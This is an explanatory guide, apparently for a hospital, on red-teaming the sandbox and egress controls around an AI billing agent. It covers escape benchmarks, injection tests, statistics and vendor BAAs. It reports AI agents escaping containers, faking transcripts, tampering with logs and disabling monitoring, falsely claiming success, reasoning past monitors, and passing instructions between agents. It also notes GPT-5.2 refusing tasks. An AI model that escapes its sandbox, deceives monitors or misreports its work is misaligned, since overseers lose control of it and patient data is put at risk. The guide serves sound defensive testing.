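A hospital that doesn't want to write every attempt itself can start from a public set. Inspect Evals' *SandboxBench*, which AISI hosts, contains 15 challenges. The agent must escape from a container in eight of them, send data past network restrictions in three, and find planted credentials in four. The hospital can run the challenges on its own sandbox configuration.

Seven of the eight escape challenges contain a deliberate configuration mistake of the types described earlier. The eighth uses a default container with no planted weakness. To pass, the agent must write a particular marker on the host, and a separate container checks whether the marker is there. Reading a host file or pointing out the mistake doesn't count.

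Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 11 of the 15 challenges: five on escaping the container, all three on sending data out, and three on finding credentials. It had hints about the techniques, and the developers have not published results without hints. GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini also escaped from five of the seven weakened containers. These are old models, so a hospital should expect current ones to do better.

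The failed attacks show why positive controls matter. Gemini didn't obtain credentials from the cloud metadata service because the test environment had no such service. In one escape challenge, the container lacked software the attack needed. Neither result is evidence of a strong boundary. Inspect Evals acknowledges that "Contained" can mean either that the sandbox blocked the technique or that the agent never successfully attempted it.

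A hospital can use the seven weakened containers to check whether its attacking agent is capable enough for the test. If the agent escapes from most of them but not from the hospital's own sandbox, that is stronger evidence that the sandbox is secure. If it can't escape from any of them, it is too weak to test the hospital's sandbox. *SandboxEscapeBench*, a separate AISI benchmark, measures how often models escape.

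SandboxBench tests for data leaving the sandbox by checking whether a planted secret appears in the agent's output. The secret starts inside the container, so an agent might print it without sending it anywhere. The hospital's listening server gives better evidence because it records only what arrives. SandboxBench also has no challenges for other tenants' data, leftover files, database limits or payments, so the hospital would have to write those itself.

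### Testing the model separately

The hospital also needs to know how often its model acts on hostile text, which requires a separate test with its own result. The testers give the real billing agent a set of letters and insurers' statements. Some contain hidden instructions, some contain false claims, and some are ordinary. The testers count the harmful tool calls the model requests, whether or not a control blocks them. They should also count how many ordinary letters the agent handles correctly, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

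The test should run the model with the hospital's own harness and instructions. OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure in its hacking evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the harness and instructions from its public product. A score for the bare model may therefore be a poor guide to how the billing agent will behave.

These letters resemble the deceptive emails that companies send to test their own staff. NIST advises people who run these staff tests to report which tactics worked and which didn't. The same record would help the hospital compare model versions, since a new model can change which tactics work even if the proxy and database stay the same.

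### Running the test

With the copy built and the permissions signed, the testers could work in this order:

1. Check the outer layer. From inside each sandbox, try a few harmless connections and name lookups, and confirm that the firewall refuses and records them.
2. Start a dummy session and stop it from outside, to make sure that the emergency stop works.
3. Run every attempt in the matrix on the weakened copies.
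4. Run the same attempts on the intended configuration.
5. Let a human tester, and then an AI agent, look for routes that the prepared attempts missed.
6. End the sessions, wait until the promised deletion time has passed and search for leftovers.
7. Remove the canaries, revoke the test keys and compare the payment company's records with the payments that the testers intended to make.

The AI agent in step 5 needs the closest supervision. Anthropic recommends telling such an agent to stop and report if it escapes. It also recommends phrasing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim can lead the model to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

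Anthropic says evaluators should also confirm that a task is solvable, because agents that get stuck tend to look for solutions elsewhere. OpenAI's incident supports this. Its models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. An agent told to escape from a well-built sandbox has an impossible task. A hospital can instead ask it to make a fixed list of attempts and report the results, which it can do even if every boundary holds.

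The testers shouldn't rely on what the agent writes about its own actions. METR found that agents had successfully faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, making it look as if they had run different commands. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Records from the firewall, the database and the payment company are safer evidence, because the agent can't edit them from inside its sandbox.

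An agent's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors on its incident records, they missed the malicious package case. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this. An automatic stop should depend on events that the agent can't explain away, such as a connection to an unlisted address.

### When to stop and whom to call

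The rules of engagement should require the testers to stop at once if:

- a real patient's record or another customer's data appears anywhere
- traffic reaches a system outside the agreed scope
- real money moves that the plan didn't include
- a monitor or log stops working
- the hospital's or a vendor's normal service slows down or fails
- nobody can say whether the next action is in scope

If real data appears, the testers should record where they found it without copying it, and tell the hospital's privacy officer. The hospital may have to treat the discovery as a breach, even though its own testers found the data.

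Each organisation should name an emergency contact who will answer the phone during the test, and a deputy. The *Rules of Engagement Template* from RMA Security, a small security firm, lets either party halt testing immediately. The hospital should let anyone involved stop the test, but only one named person should be able to restart it. Since its incident, OpenAI has clarified who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

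A hospital has no reason to wait that long. The testers lose an afternoon at most if they stop a test by mistake, so they should stop first and investigate afterwards.

### Grading the findings

After the test, the hospital has to decide which faults to fix first. It should grade each one by the harm it could cause with real patients and real money, since a simple mistake may expose far more than a clever attack. A possible scale is:

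| Grade | What the test found | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Data could reach a stranger, or money could leave, with nothing else in the way | Switches the agent off until a retest succeeds |
| High | A boundary failed, but another control stopped the attempt | Restricts the agent and fixes the fault within days |
| Medium | The boundary held, but no alert reached a person | Fixes the alert within a month |
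| Low | The agent learned details that could help an attacker | Fixes it in the next routine update |

Suppose the proxy checks the claim number in an insurer query but not the reason code, and a tester uses the reason code to send a canary patient's name to the imitation site. The finding might be rated high severity if only the insurer's staff could read the query on the real site, but it would be critical if other clinics could read it. In either case, the fix is to make the proxy accept only reason codes from a fixed list.

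A fault's priority also depends on how many accounts it exposes. One that exposes all 600,000 deserves attention before one that exposes only the night's forty, even if both are critical.

### The report

NIST expects a penetration test report to describe the vulnerabilities, rate their risk and explain how to reduce it. For the billing agent, the report should also list the exact versions of the model, the harness, the software image and the configuration files, because the results apply only to those versions. For every row of the matrix, it should give the results on both copies, the time until an alert reached someone, and the person responsible for any fix. It should also name any untested boundaries, such as the vendor's host if the vendor refused permission.

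The detailed steps of a successful attack belong in a separate document that only the people fixing the flaw can open. The sandbox vendor needs the details of any flaw in its own product, but not a list of the hospital's other weaknesses.

### Retesting after fixes and changes

When retesting, testers should repeat the successful attempt on the repaired system and on a weakened copy, and look for other routes through the same boundary. OpenAI blocked the flaw it knew about in its package server, but its agents used a different one when the evaluations resumed. If the hospital blocks one form of name lookup, the testers should try the others before they close the finding.

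The hospital should also repeat the relevant rows after any change to the model, the tools, the allowlist, the database permissions or the payment limits. A change that seems unrelated to security can also open a gap. OpenAI notes that gaps often appear when several apparently unrelated changes combine over days or weeks.

Full tests are expensive. In 2008, NIST thought an annual penetration test might be enough, with cheaper checks in between. OpenAI now recommends continuous testing by AI agents, which is more than most hospitals could supervise safely. A reasonable compromise is to run the full matrix at least as often as the hospital's legal and contractual duties require, and to automate the simplest checks. Before each night's session, the harness could try one forbidden connection, request one canary patient's record and look for one file from the night before. If any attempt succeeded,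 the harness would cancel the session, alert the on-call manager and leave the forty accounts until morning.

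## What escape-test results can and cannot show

Suppose the hospital's testers tell an AI agent to break out of the microVM that runs the billing script, and it fails five times. The hospital can infer little from those five failures about how likely the next attempt is to succeed, and the best public figures on escapes come from containers that researchers weakened on purpose.

### SandboxEscapeBench

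Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at AISI, describe SandboxEscapeBench in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*. It has 18 tasks in which an agent tries to get out of a container, each with a known weakness built in. Four tasks involve Kubernetes, eight involve the container's settings or runtime, and six involve the host's kernel. A security expert graded the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others graded them independently. A level 1 task should take a professional less than ten minutes, and a level 5 task should take one to two hours.

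The agent has a shell inside the container, usually with administrator rights. It is told to escape but not which weakness it can use. It succeeds if it reads a secret phrase from a file on the container's host, which is itself a virtual machine. Nobody watches for the attack or tries to stop it.

Each model was due to attempt each task five times, or 90 attempts in all. Each attempt had a limit on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

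| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

The last three percentages follow from the number of failures that Marchand and colleagues list for each model.

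GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of their attempts at the seven level 3 tasks and in none at levels 4 and 5. Their average across all tasks was about half, so they must have solved the six easiest almost every time. They would have scored near 100% on a benchmark with only those six tasks, and zero on one with only the five hardest. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that every breakout in this first round used a flaw that was already public.

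Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after it released Opus 4.5. Mythos solved all 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, including the five tasks that no earlier model had solved. Solving a task once is easier than solving it on every attempt, and Mythos had 40 times as many tokens as the earlier models, so the model's ability doesn't account for the whole improvement.

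### Token budgets and crashes

In the first round, the average success rate over many tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in the token budget. On a single task, however, an agent may fail every time until it has enough tokens to finish a long attack. Marchand and colleagues therefore warn against ruling out a weakness just because agents with a small budget never exploited it. Many attempts in the first round cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could easily afford a larger budget than the hospital's testers used.

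On the easy tasks, the newer models followed the same trend until they succeeded every time. On the hard tasks their results levelled off, largely because the agents kept running destructive attacks that crashed the container or virtual machine around them, leaving them unable to issue further commands. This happened in all 14 of Mythos's failures, 65% of Opus 4.6's and 47% of GPT-5.5's.

Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape, since in a real deployment it would end the agent's session and attract attention. That is a fair way to count escapes, but a hospital shouldn't take a crash as a sign that its sandbox is strong. Of the 75 attempts in which agents broke their environment, 18 left the container's host unresponsive. On a vendor's shared host, such a crash could also stop other tenants' work. The hospital should record any crash during a test as a finding and investigate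 it before running more attempts.

### Ways out that nobody had planned

While the team was developing the benchmark, models found four unintended solutions. Two used default login details the team had left on the virtual machine. The other two exploited an old kernel through a different flaw from the one the task was meant to test. The team found these shortcuts by reading the records of successful attempts, then closed them.

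The people who built these containers knew a great deal about escapes and still left openings they hadn't noticed. A hospital's engineers should expect to do the same. They should also read the full record of any successful escape, because the agent may have exploited a different flaw from the one they meant to test.

### Failures that have nothing to do with the sandbox

GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but did much worse. It refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset, and in 92% of its failures it stopped before it ran out of tokens. Opus 4.5 never stopped early. If the hospital tested its sandbox with a model like GPT-5.2, many of the failed escapes would occur because the model refused or stopped early, and a real attacker's model may do neither.

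An agent can also fail to escape because it doesn't know which weakness to look for. Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled when the team told it which weakness the container had. The same hint made little difference to GPT-5 once it had a reasonable number of tokens. The hospital should give the agent the sandbox's configuration files in some attempts, because a real attacker may know what is in them.

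Even a count of zero escapes is reliable only if the agent can't edit the records. *Airlock* notes that audits of recent incidents found agents that had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Relying on an agent's own reports can also inflate the count, since DeepSeek-R1 falsely claimed success in 87% of its failed attempts.

### Why 50% is not the escape rate of a sound sandbox

Every container in SandboxEscapeBench had at least one known weakness that allowed escape, so the 50% is an estimate of how often GPT-5 escapes when such a weakness is present. The hospital also needs to know how likely its own sandbox is to have one.

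If one in ten of a company's containers had a weakness like those in SandboxEscapeBench, and an agent could exploit it half the time, the agent would escape from about 5% of the containers. Configuring the containers carefully and patching them promptly might reduce the share with such a weakness to one in a thousand, and the escape rate to 0.05%. The agent could also escape through an unknown flaw, but the benchmark doesn't measure that chance because it uses only known flaws.

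Marchand and colleagues say their results don't show how likely an agent is to compromise a defended production system. The real risk could be lower, because such a system has monitoring and, ideally, no planted mistakes. It could also be higher, because the study used simple agents without web search or lasting memory.

### What zero escapes in *n* attempts means

Tests of a sandbox with no planted weakness usually find zero escapes. The hospital can work out how high the true escape rate could still be.

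Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume for now that every attempt has the same chance and doesn't affect the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long run of failures would be very unlikely. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce the observed run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

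(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For more than about 30 attempts, this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest escape rate not ruled out | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | More than 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

After five failed escape attempts, the escape rate could still be as high as 45%, because at that rate five attempts in a row would fail by chance one time in twenty. This doesn't mean that the rate is near 45%.

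GPT-5 failed all of its roughly 25 attempts at the hardest tasks, levels 4 and 5. The formula still allows an average success rate of up to 11%, so these failures don't show that the tasks were beyond it.

A bound of 1% would still be weak protection against a persistent attacker. If 1% of hijacked sessions ended in an escape, 69 such sessions would carry an even chance of at least one escape. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 failed attempts. That would be affordable at a dollar each, but attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens would cost far more.

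### Repeated attempts are not independent

The formula gives too low a bound if the attempts are alike. An agent that starts 300 times with the same model, instructions and sandbox will often try the same ideas. If it tries only five different ideas, 60 times each, the hospital has learned little more than it would from five attempts, and the bound should be closer to 45% than to 1%.

If the microVM has a flaw that this agent never looks for, the agent could fail to escape 300 times, or 3,000, while an attacker who knows about the flaw gets out on the first attempt. More runs with the same agent wouldn't help. The testers would learn more by changing the model, the instructions, the starting access and the information the agent receives, and by including a human expert.

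Real attackers can also keep notes and learn from their failures, so their hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, used messages to share what they had found. A test usually starts each agent afresh, so some of the hospital's test agents should receive the notes from earlier attempts.

Test results can also depend on how long each attempt runs. On one SandboxEscapeBench task, the successful attempts all used a similar number of tokens, which suggests that an agent needs a certain amount of uninterrupted work to escape. On another, successful attempts ranged from short to long, so running many short attempts might produce an escape sooner. A hospital that doesn't know which kind of weakness its sandbox has should run both long attempts and many short ones.

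### How a stronger model voids an old result

A bound applies only to the agents that the hospital tested. If the best model available in November 2025 failed to escape 300 times, the bound would cover only that model. Five months later, Mythos solved tasks that no earlier model in the study had solved, although the containers had not changed. Newly published flaws can also invalidate an old result, even if the hospital keeps the same model and sandbox.

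Testers should attack the sandbox with the most capable model they can get, even if the hospital has already tested the model its billing agent uses and that model hasn't changed. An attacker may have a stronger model and could use it to write code in advance and put it in a letter, so that the billing agent would only have to run it. For the same reason, the testers should repeat the test when a clearly stronger model appears.

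### Is sandboxing enough?

Security researchers disagree about how far to rely on these boundaries. Dinaburg (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that a model built for security work escaped from an ordinary developer's virtual machine three times, even after updates. Schneier (2026) writes in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that this approach won't work.

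One escape shows that code can break out of a virtual machine, but not how often this happens. This escape was from a general-purpose virtual machine, which exposes more code to attack than a stripped-down microVM does. The hospital still has good reason to prefer a microVM to a container, but it shouldn't assume that escape is impossible.

Green raises the problem that even perfectly sandboxed agents could influence one another through services they share. OpenAI's agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet the instructions they left for one another on the package server changed what the recipients did. Green, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that email, Slack or shared documents could connect people's personal agents in the same way. A hijacked agent could then hijack the next one, as a computer worm spreads from machine to machine. According to Green, researchers at OpenAI have shown that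 models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although nobody seems to have found one in the wild.

An escape test examines one sandbox at a time and looks for code that gets out, so it wouldn't detect a hijacked agent sending instructions to another agent by an approved route. Suppose a hospital's billing agent sends queries to an insurer, whose own agent reads them. If the billing agent were hijacked, it could write instructions for the insurer's agent into a free-text field. Limiting each query to a claim number and a reason code would leave little room for such instructions.

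An escape test would also miss the misuse of permitted access in an example from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). A gym's agent had limits on which service it could call, but not on whose reservation it could act on.

Others think the recent incidents mostly show bad sandboxing. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison also quotes, believes even a freely downloadable model from 2025, with the right tools around it, could have made this kind of escape from most networks. He thinks the incident surprises only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. The essay *ai safety vs security* blames two mistakes in OpenAI's network rules: blocking one type of web request as if that would prevent all writing, and allowing an entire cloud-storage domain. The hospital's egress rules could contain either mistake.

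Modal, a sandbox vendor, gives a similar account of its small part in the Hugging Face incident. Its technology chief said the agent used sandboxes that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet, but that Modal's isolation was never compromised. The explanation is plausible, though Modal is defending its own product.

Better configuration would not have prevented everything, because a checklist of known mistakes would not have found the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server. But placing a server with internet access within the agents' reach was a design decision, and OpenAI could have decided differently without knowing about any flaw.

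Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, look for a position between those of the AI safety community and security researchers. They describe how the safety community has largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, the problem of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. On that view, alignment will get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. The hospital can't do much about alignment because it doesn't train the model, but it can choose what the agent is able to reach. The security researchers' advice is therefore more useful to it, even if the safety community is right about the cause.

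Doubts about sandboxes are not a reason to prefer the alternatives, which can also fail. Johann Rehberger, who studies prompt injection, reports finding an attack on Claude Code's automatic approval mode that works 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the approval mode blocked Claude's command. Rehberger advised running unattended coding agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, with restricted outbound network access and no credentials inside.

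### Tests in which the boundary held

There is little published evidence that a well-configured sandbox resists current models. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* found only six papers on escapes and similar attacks, and not all of them test whether an agent can get out. Willison reports that GPT-5.5 had so far failed to break out of a small Python sandbox based on WebAssembly, a format for running code with very limited access to the host computer. That was an informal test of an early release. In Red Hat's experiment, a Kata microVM stopped an attack that crossed between ordinary containers, but the team tried only that attack on the boundary.

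The evidence on hardened containers is even weaker. The security company Edera quotes the SandboxEscapeBench paper as saying that correctly configured, up-to-date container software is still appropriate for current models. The updated paper, which includes the Mythos results, instead recommends treating "plain Docker isolation" as insufficient by default. Its tests can't show whether correctly configured containers are sufficient, because every container tested had a planted weakness.

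Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* describes a test of the company's own product, which runs each workload in a microVM. Edera claims the product blocked 16 of the 18 SandboxEscapeBench scenarios and reduced the harm from another. In the remaining scenario, the operator had given the sandbox access to the host's files, and Edera's team could read and change them. The company ran 14 scenarios on a live system and assessed the other four on paper.

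Most of these scenarios depend on a container sharing its host's kernel or on software that Edera doesn't use, so any design with a separate kernel should block many of them. They are a good test of whether Edera's product behaves like a virtual machine, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent could break the hypervisor underneath.

Edera's second test addresses that question more directly. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights in one of its sandboxes, the product's technical documents and answers to every question it asked. The agent tried for days and didn't escape, despite having more access than most attackers would. But Edera chose the model, ran the test and sells the product. If the whole effort counts as one attempt, the formula rules out only escape rates above 95%. Mythos also did considerably better than Opus 4.6 on SandboxEscapeBench, so the result may not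 apply to it.

Edera concludes that the expected escape rate falls from about 50% to zero, but neither test is enough to support that. A hospital whose vendor makes a similar claim should ask which model made the attempts, how many attempts there were, how many tokens each could use, how many ended in a crash, and whether the same agent escaped from a deliberately weakened copy of the sandbox. It should also ask when the test took place, because results from before April 2026 predate the first model that solved the whole benchmark.

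## What sandbox vendors promise and which services their contracts cover

A hospital that rents a sandbox needs to know how well the product isolates code and whether the vendor's business associate agreement (BAA) covers that product. A signed BAA may exclude the feature an engineer wants to use, and even a covered feature may have unrestricted internet access.

E2B's *Security and compliance*, Modal's security page and Vercel's *Understanding Sandboxes* describe sandboxes that customers rent to run code from AI agents. Anthropic mainly sells access to its models, but it also runs code for customers in its own sandboxes. The table compares the four companies' contracts and documentation as of autumn 2026. "Not stated" means that the answer isn't in the documents, and "not checked" means that a buyer still has to look it up.

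| | E2B | Modal | Vercel | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of main documents | September to October 2026 | November 2026 | August to September 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| Isolation | Firecracker microVM | gVisor or a virtual machine | Firecracker microVM | Temporary container for code in chat |
| Outgoing connections by default | Any public address | Any public address | Any public address | Not checked |
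| BAA | Enterprise plan | Enterprise plan | Enterprise plan, or a paid addition to the Pro plan | Enterprise plan or API, once activated |
| Exclusions from the BAA | Not stated | Older storage volumes, images, memory snapshots, "user code" | Not stated | API code execution, network access from code in chat, data sent through connectors, and others |
| Retention | Deletes a sandbox at timeout, keeps a paused one indefinitely | Memory snapshots 7 days, disk snapshots 30 days by default | Saves the disk whenever a sandbox stops, by default | Up to 30 days for API code execution; chat not checked |
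| Customer's own cloud account | AWS or Google Cloud, on the Enterprise plan | Not checked | No, runs on Vercel's infrastructure | Unavailable under the HIPAA settings for Claude Code |
| Customer's own tests | Prior written consent | Bug bounty by invitation | Public hacking challenge; general policy not checked | Not checked |

Google's BAA for its cloud covers only the services on a published list, and customers who buy through an independent reseller have to rely on the reseller's agreement instead. Daytona, another sandbox vendor, restricts network access on its two lower billing tiers and allows full internet access by default on the two upper ones. A hospital that tested its sandbox on a lower tier and then upgraded could therefore open a network route that was closed during the test. AWS, Microsoft and OpenAI also offer places to run agents' code, and a hospital considering them should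 check their terms against every row of the table.

### Default settings that a hospital should change

E2B, Modal and Vercel all let customers block outgoing connections completely, and the hospital should do so for the billing script.

Allowlists need more care. When a customer allows a domain name, E2B automatically allows lookups through a public DNS server as well, according to its *Internet access*. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* warns that a policy that allows only address ranges leaves name lookups unrestricted. Either setting would leave open the DNS route that could carry data from forty accounts out of the sandbox in 80 seconds. Modal can filter by domain name but doesn't inspect the requests, according to its *Networking and security*.

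E2B always blocks internal addresses, including the range that cloud metadata services use. A blocked connection can still look successful from inside the sandbox, even though no data reaches the destination. Testers who don't check their listening server could therefore record a leak that never happened.

Incoming connections can be a risk too. In E2B projects created since 30 October 2026, outsiders need an access token by default to reach a sandbox. Older projects keep their previous setting, which is public if nobody ever saved a choice. E2B warns that on a public sandbox, anyone with the address of its code-running service can run code and read files. A hospital with an older project should make sure its sandboxes require a token before it sends any patient data.

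Vercel saves the disk by default. This suits programmers who want to resume their work, but it would carry one night's accounts into the next session, so the hospital would have to turn the setting off. E2B's default is safer because the sandbox is deleted after five minutes unless the customer sets a longer time. If an engineer chooses to pause sandboxes instead, E2B saves the memory and disk and keeps them until someone deletes them or sets a limit.

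### What Anthropic's BAA covers

Anthropic publishes a list of the features its BAA covers. As of 7 November 2026, code execution in its API was outside the BAA, and customers with a HIPAA-ready API account couldn't use it. The same was true of uploaded files, the tool that fetches web pages and the batch service. Code execution in the enterprise chat service was inside the BAA, except for network access and the use of external websites.

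The BAA also covered the API's bash tool, although agents use it to run code too. Anthropic runs API code execution scripts on its own computers, but with the bash tool the model only writes the command, and the customer's harness runs it wherever the customer chooses. The billing agent can therefore write its script through the bash tool, but once the forty rows reach the sandbox vendor's host, only that vendor's BAA covers them.

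Coverage also depends on when the hospital accepted the BAA. The covered chat features require a version accepted after 2 December 2025, and the covered API features require one accepted after 1 April 2026. A hospital that signed earlier may not be covered for everything on the list. The BAA applies only to the account that accepted it, so if a research department opened a second account, that account would not be covered.

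Whether the BAA covers a program can depend on how the program is used. Anthropic's BAA covers Claude Code when it runs in a terminal with the HIPAA settings applied and connects directly to Anthropic. It doesn't cover the Claude Code extension for the VS Code editor, or Claude Code when a cloud company such as Amazon provides the model. Some uncovered features work without an administrator turning them on, so Anthropic advises administrators to tell staff to keep patient data out of them.

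Coverage doesn't mean that a feature is safe. For example, Anthropic's BAA covers Claude Code in a mode that bypasses permission requests, and Anthropic lets the customer decide whether to allow that mode.

### How one conversation moves in and out of coverage

Suppose a billing clerk uses Anthropic's enterprise chat the next morning to look into the account where the insurer's figure made no sense. The hospital has activated the BAA and allowed one connector, which links the chat to an online file store.

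| Step | Inside Anthropic's BAA? |
|---|---|
| The clerk pastes the account into the chat | Yes |
| Claude runs a script to recalculate the balance | Yes |
| The script contacts the insurer's website for a fee list | No |
| Claude uses web search to look up the procedure code | Yes |
| Claude saves its findings in the file store through the connector | No, for the data that goes to the file store |
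| The clerk asks for a draft letter to the patient | Yes |

The conversation twice leaves coverage and returns, and the clerk might not notice any of these changes. A step outside Anthropic's BAA isn't necessarily a HIPAA violation. A request for a public fee list may contain no patient data, and the company that runs the file store may have its own BAA with the hospital. But someone has to check this for every destination before staff start using the feature.

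Anthropic lets customers export activity records to their own monitoring tools, but its BAA doesn't cover the exported data. For Cowork, these records include session content by default, so a hospital that turned on the export to improve security could send patient data to a monitoring company with which it has no BAA.

The hospital can reduce these risks by turning off every connector that staff don't need. It should also keep a list of the remaining data flows, with the contract that covers each one.

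### Unclear coverage at Modal and Vercel

Modal's exclusion of "user code" could be a problem for the billing agent, which writes and runs code. Modal tells customers not to use PHI in the excluded areas. The most natural reading is that PHI must not appear in a program's text, but data the program processes may still be covered. An agent could easily break that rule by copying the forty rows into its Python script instead of reading them from a file. The harness should check for this, and the hospital should get Modal's interpretation in writing.

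Modal's BAA also excludes memory snapshots, though it covers disk snapshots, so an engineer who used a memory snapshot to save a patient session would break Modal's rules.

Vercel's coverage of Sandbox is less clear. *HIPAA Compliance on Vercel*, Taylor's August 2025 guide, lists the services that the BAA covers but doesn't name Sandbox. Vercel's *Business Associate Agreement* contains no product list and applies broadly to agreements under which a customer gives Vercel PHI. Sandbox probably falls within that wording, but a hospital should ask Vercel to confirm the coverage in the contract to avoid a dispute after a breach.

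The same agreement lets Vercel de-identify patient data and use the de-identified data for any purpose. Agents can sometimes link such data back to people, so the hospital should try to have this clause removed.

### E2B's promises and its standard terms

E2B says that each sandbox runs in its own microVM, so code from one customer "cannot read or reach another's". But its standard contract, the *Terms of Service* last changed in December 2024, provides the service "as is" and doesn't guarantee that it is free of errors. It limits E2B's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, or $1,000 if the customer paid nothing.

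If the hospital pays $20,000 a year and processes forty accounts a night, a breach exposing a full year's accounts would affect 14,600 of them, and the hospital could recover at most about $1.37 for each. Such limits are common in standard terms, so the hospital should negotiate a higher one in its enterprise agreement. E2B's terms also give it a permanent licence to use submitted data to provide its service and run its business. The hospital's BAA should explicitly override this licence.

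E2B signs BAAs only with customers on its Enterprise plan and tells everyone else not to send it PHI. Its managed sandboxes run on Google Cloud and use Google's default encryption for stored data. E2B holds no encryption keys for that storage, so it can't destroy a session's key to make leftover copies unreadable. The hospital would have to encrypt the rows itself or rely on Google to delete the leftover copies.

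Enterprise customers can instead have E2B run the sandboxes in their own AWS or Google Cloud account. The patient data, snapshots and logs then stay in the hospital's account, and the hospital controls encryption and retention. But the hospital also needs its own BAA with the cloud company, must check that the BAA covers each cloud service it uses, and remains responsible for the account's compliance.

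E2B still operates the sandboxes in this arrangement, so the hospital should keep its BAA with E2B as well. E2B's security page mentions only processor and memory statistics leaving the customer's account. Its enterprise page adds that E2B receives control traffic, the instructions that create and manage sandboxes. The hospital should therefore keep patient details out of sandbox names and settings.

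### Who is responsible for what

The vendor is responsible for the host, and the customer decides what the code can reach. Cloudflare's *Sandbox security* advises customers to assume that untrusted code will use every file, credential and network connection available in its sandbox.

Modal divides the work in more detail. It is responsible for flaws in its isolation, and it promises to patch critical flaws in its own systems within 24 hours of a fix becoming available and serious ones within a week. Customers have to patch the software they install in their sandboxes, keep passwords out of the sandboxes, and run AI-generated code in one of the products Modal designed for untrusted code, with limits on network access and running time. If an engineer ran the billing script in one of Modal's ordinary functions instead, the script could by default reach other resources in the hospital's Modal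 account, and the hospital would be responsible for the mistake.

For payment data, Vercel's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers responsible for choosing a payment company whose form sends card details directly to that company. Vercel also offers a matrix that assigns each PCI duty to Vercel or the customer. The matrix would help a hospital show its PCI assessor which duties the hospital is responsible for.

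### What SOC 2 establishes about isolation

Most sandbox vendors advertise a SOC 2 report, which follows a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its controls, and an independent auditor tests them. A Type II report is stronger evidence than a Type I report because it covers whether the controls worked throughout a period, not just their design on a particular date.

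The framework has five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The vendor chooses which ones its report covers. Vercel's covers security, confidentiality and availability, according to its *Security & Compliance Measures*.

An auditor might check that employees need two-factor authentication, that the vendor removed access when someone left, and that it fixed serious flaws on time. Modal says standards such as SOC 2 are mainly about controlling employees' access. A SOC 2 report is therefore some of the best evidence a hospital can get about the risk from a vendor's dishonest or careless employees.

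A SOC 2 report provides much weaker evidence about escapes. An auditor could confirm that the vendor starts every sandbox in a microVM, but wouldn't normally try to break out of one. E2B lists microVM isolation among the controls tested under SOC 2, but the control could have been tested without anyone attacking the microVM. E2B acknowledges that SOC 2 "does not certify a product". If the audit includes a penetration test, the auditor usually checks that it took place and that the vendor dealt with the findings, so the hospital has to read the test report itself.

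A SOC 2 report can also leave out companies the vendor depends on. E2B's sandboxes run on Google's computers, so a hospital may need Google's report too. Each report covers a past period, so vendors issue a bridge letter for the time until the next one. The vendor normally writes this letter itself, so it is weaker evidence than the audit.

### What a BAA establishes about isolation

A BAA is a legal promise and doesn't show whether the sandbox works. Vercel's BAA requires "all appropriate safeguards" without naming an isolation technology, and it gives customers no right to test. Vercel has to report an unauthorised disclosure within five days of discovering it, so an undetected disclosure would go unreported.

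Reporting duties may also exclude failed attacks. Google's BAA serves as a general notice that such attacks happen, so Google doesn't have to report each one. If the hospital wants alerts about blocked attacks, as its test plan expects, it has to ask the vendor for them separately.

### Permission to test

E2B's terms forbid customers to "assess, probe, monitor, scan or test the vulnerability" of its service or to store malicious code there. E2B says customers can test with its prior written consent. Without it, even searching for another account's canary could break the contract. E2B can suspend an account without notice if it considers the customer's activity a security risk, so an unauthorised test could also stop the nightly billing.

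The consent should therefore describe the planned attempts in plain terms, including any hostile code and any AI agent that will act as a tester. It should name both test accounts and the dates.

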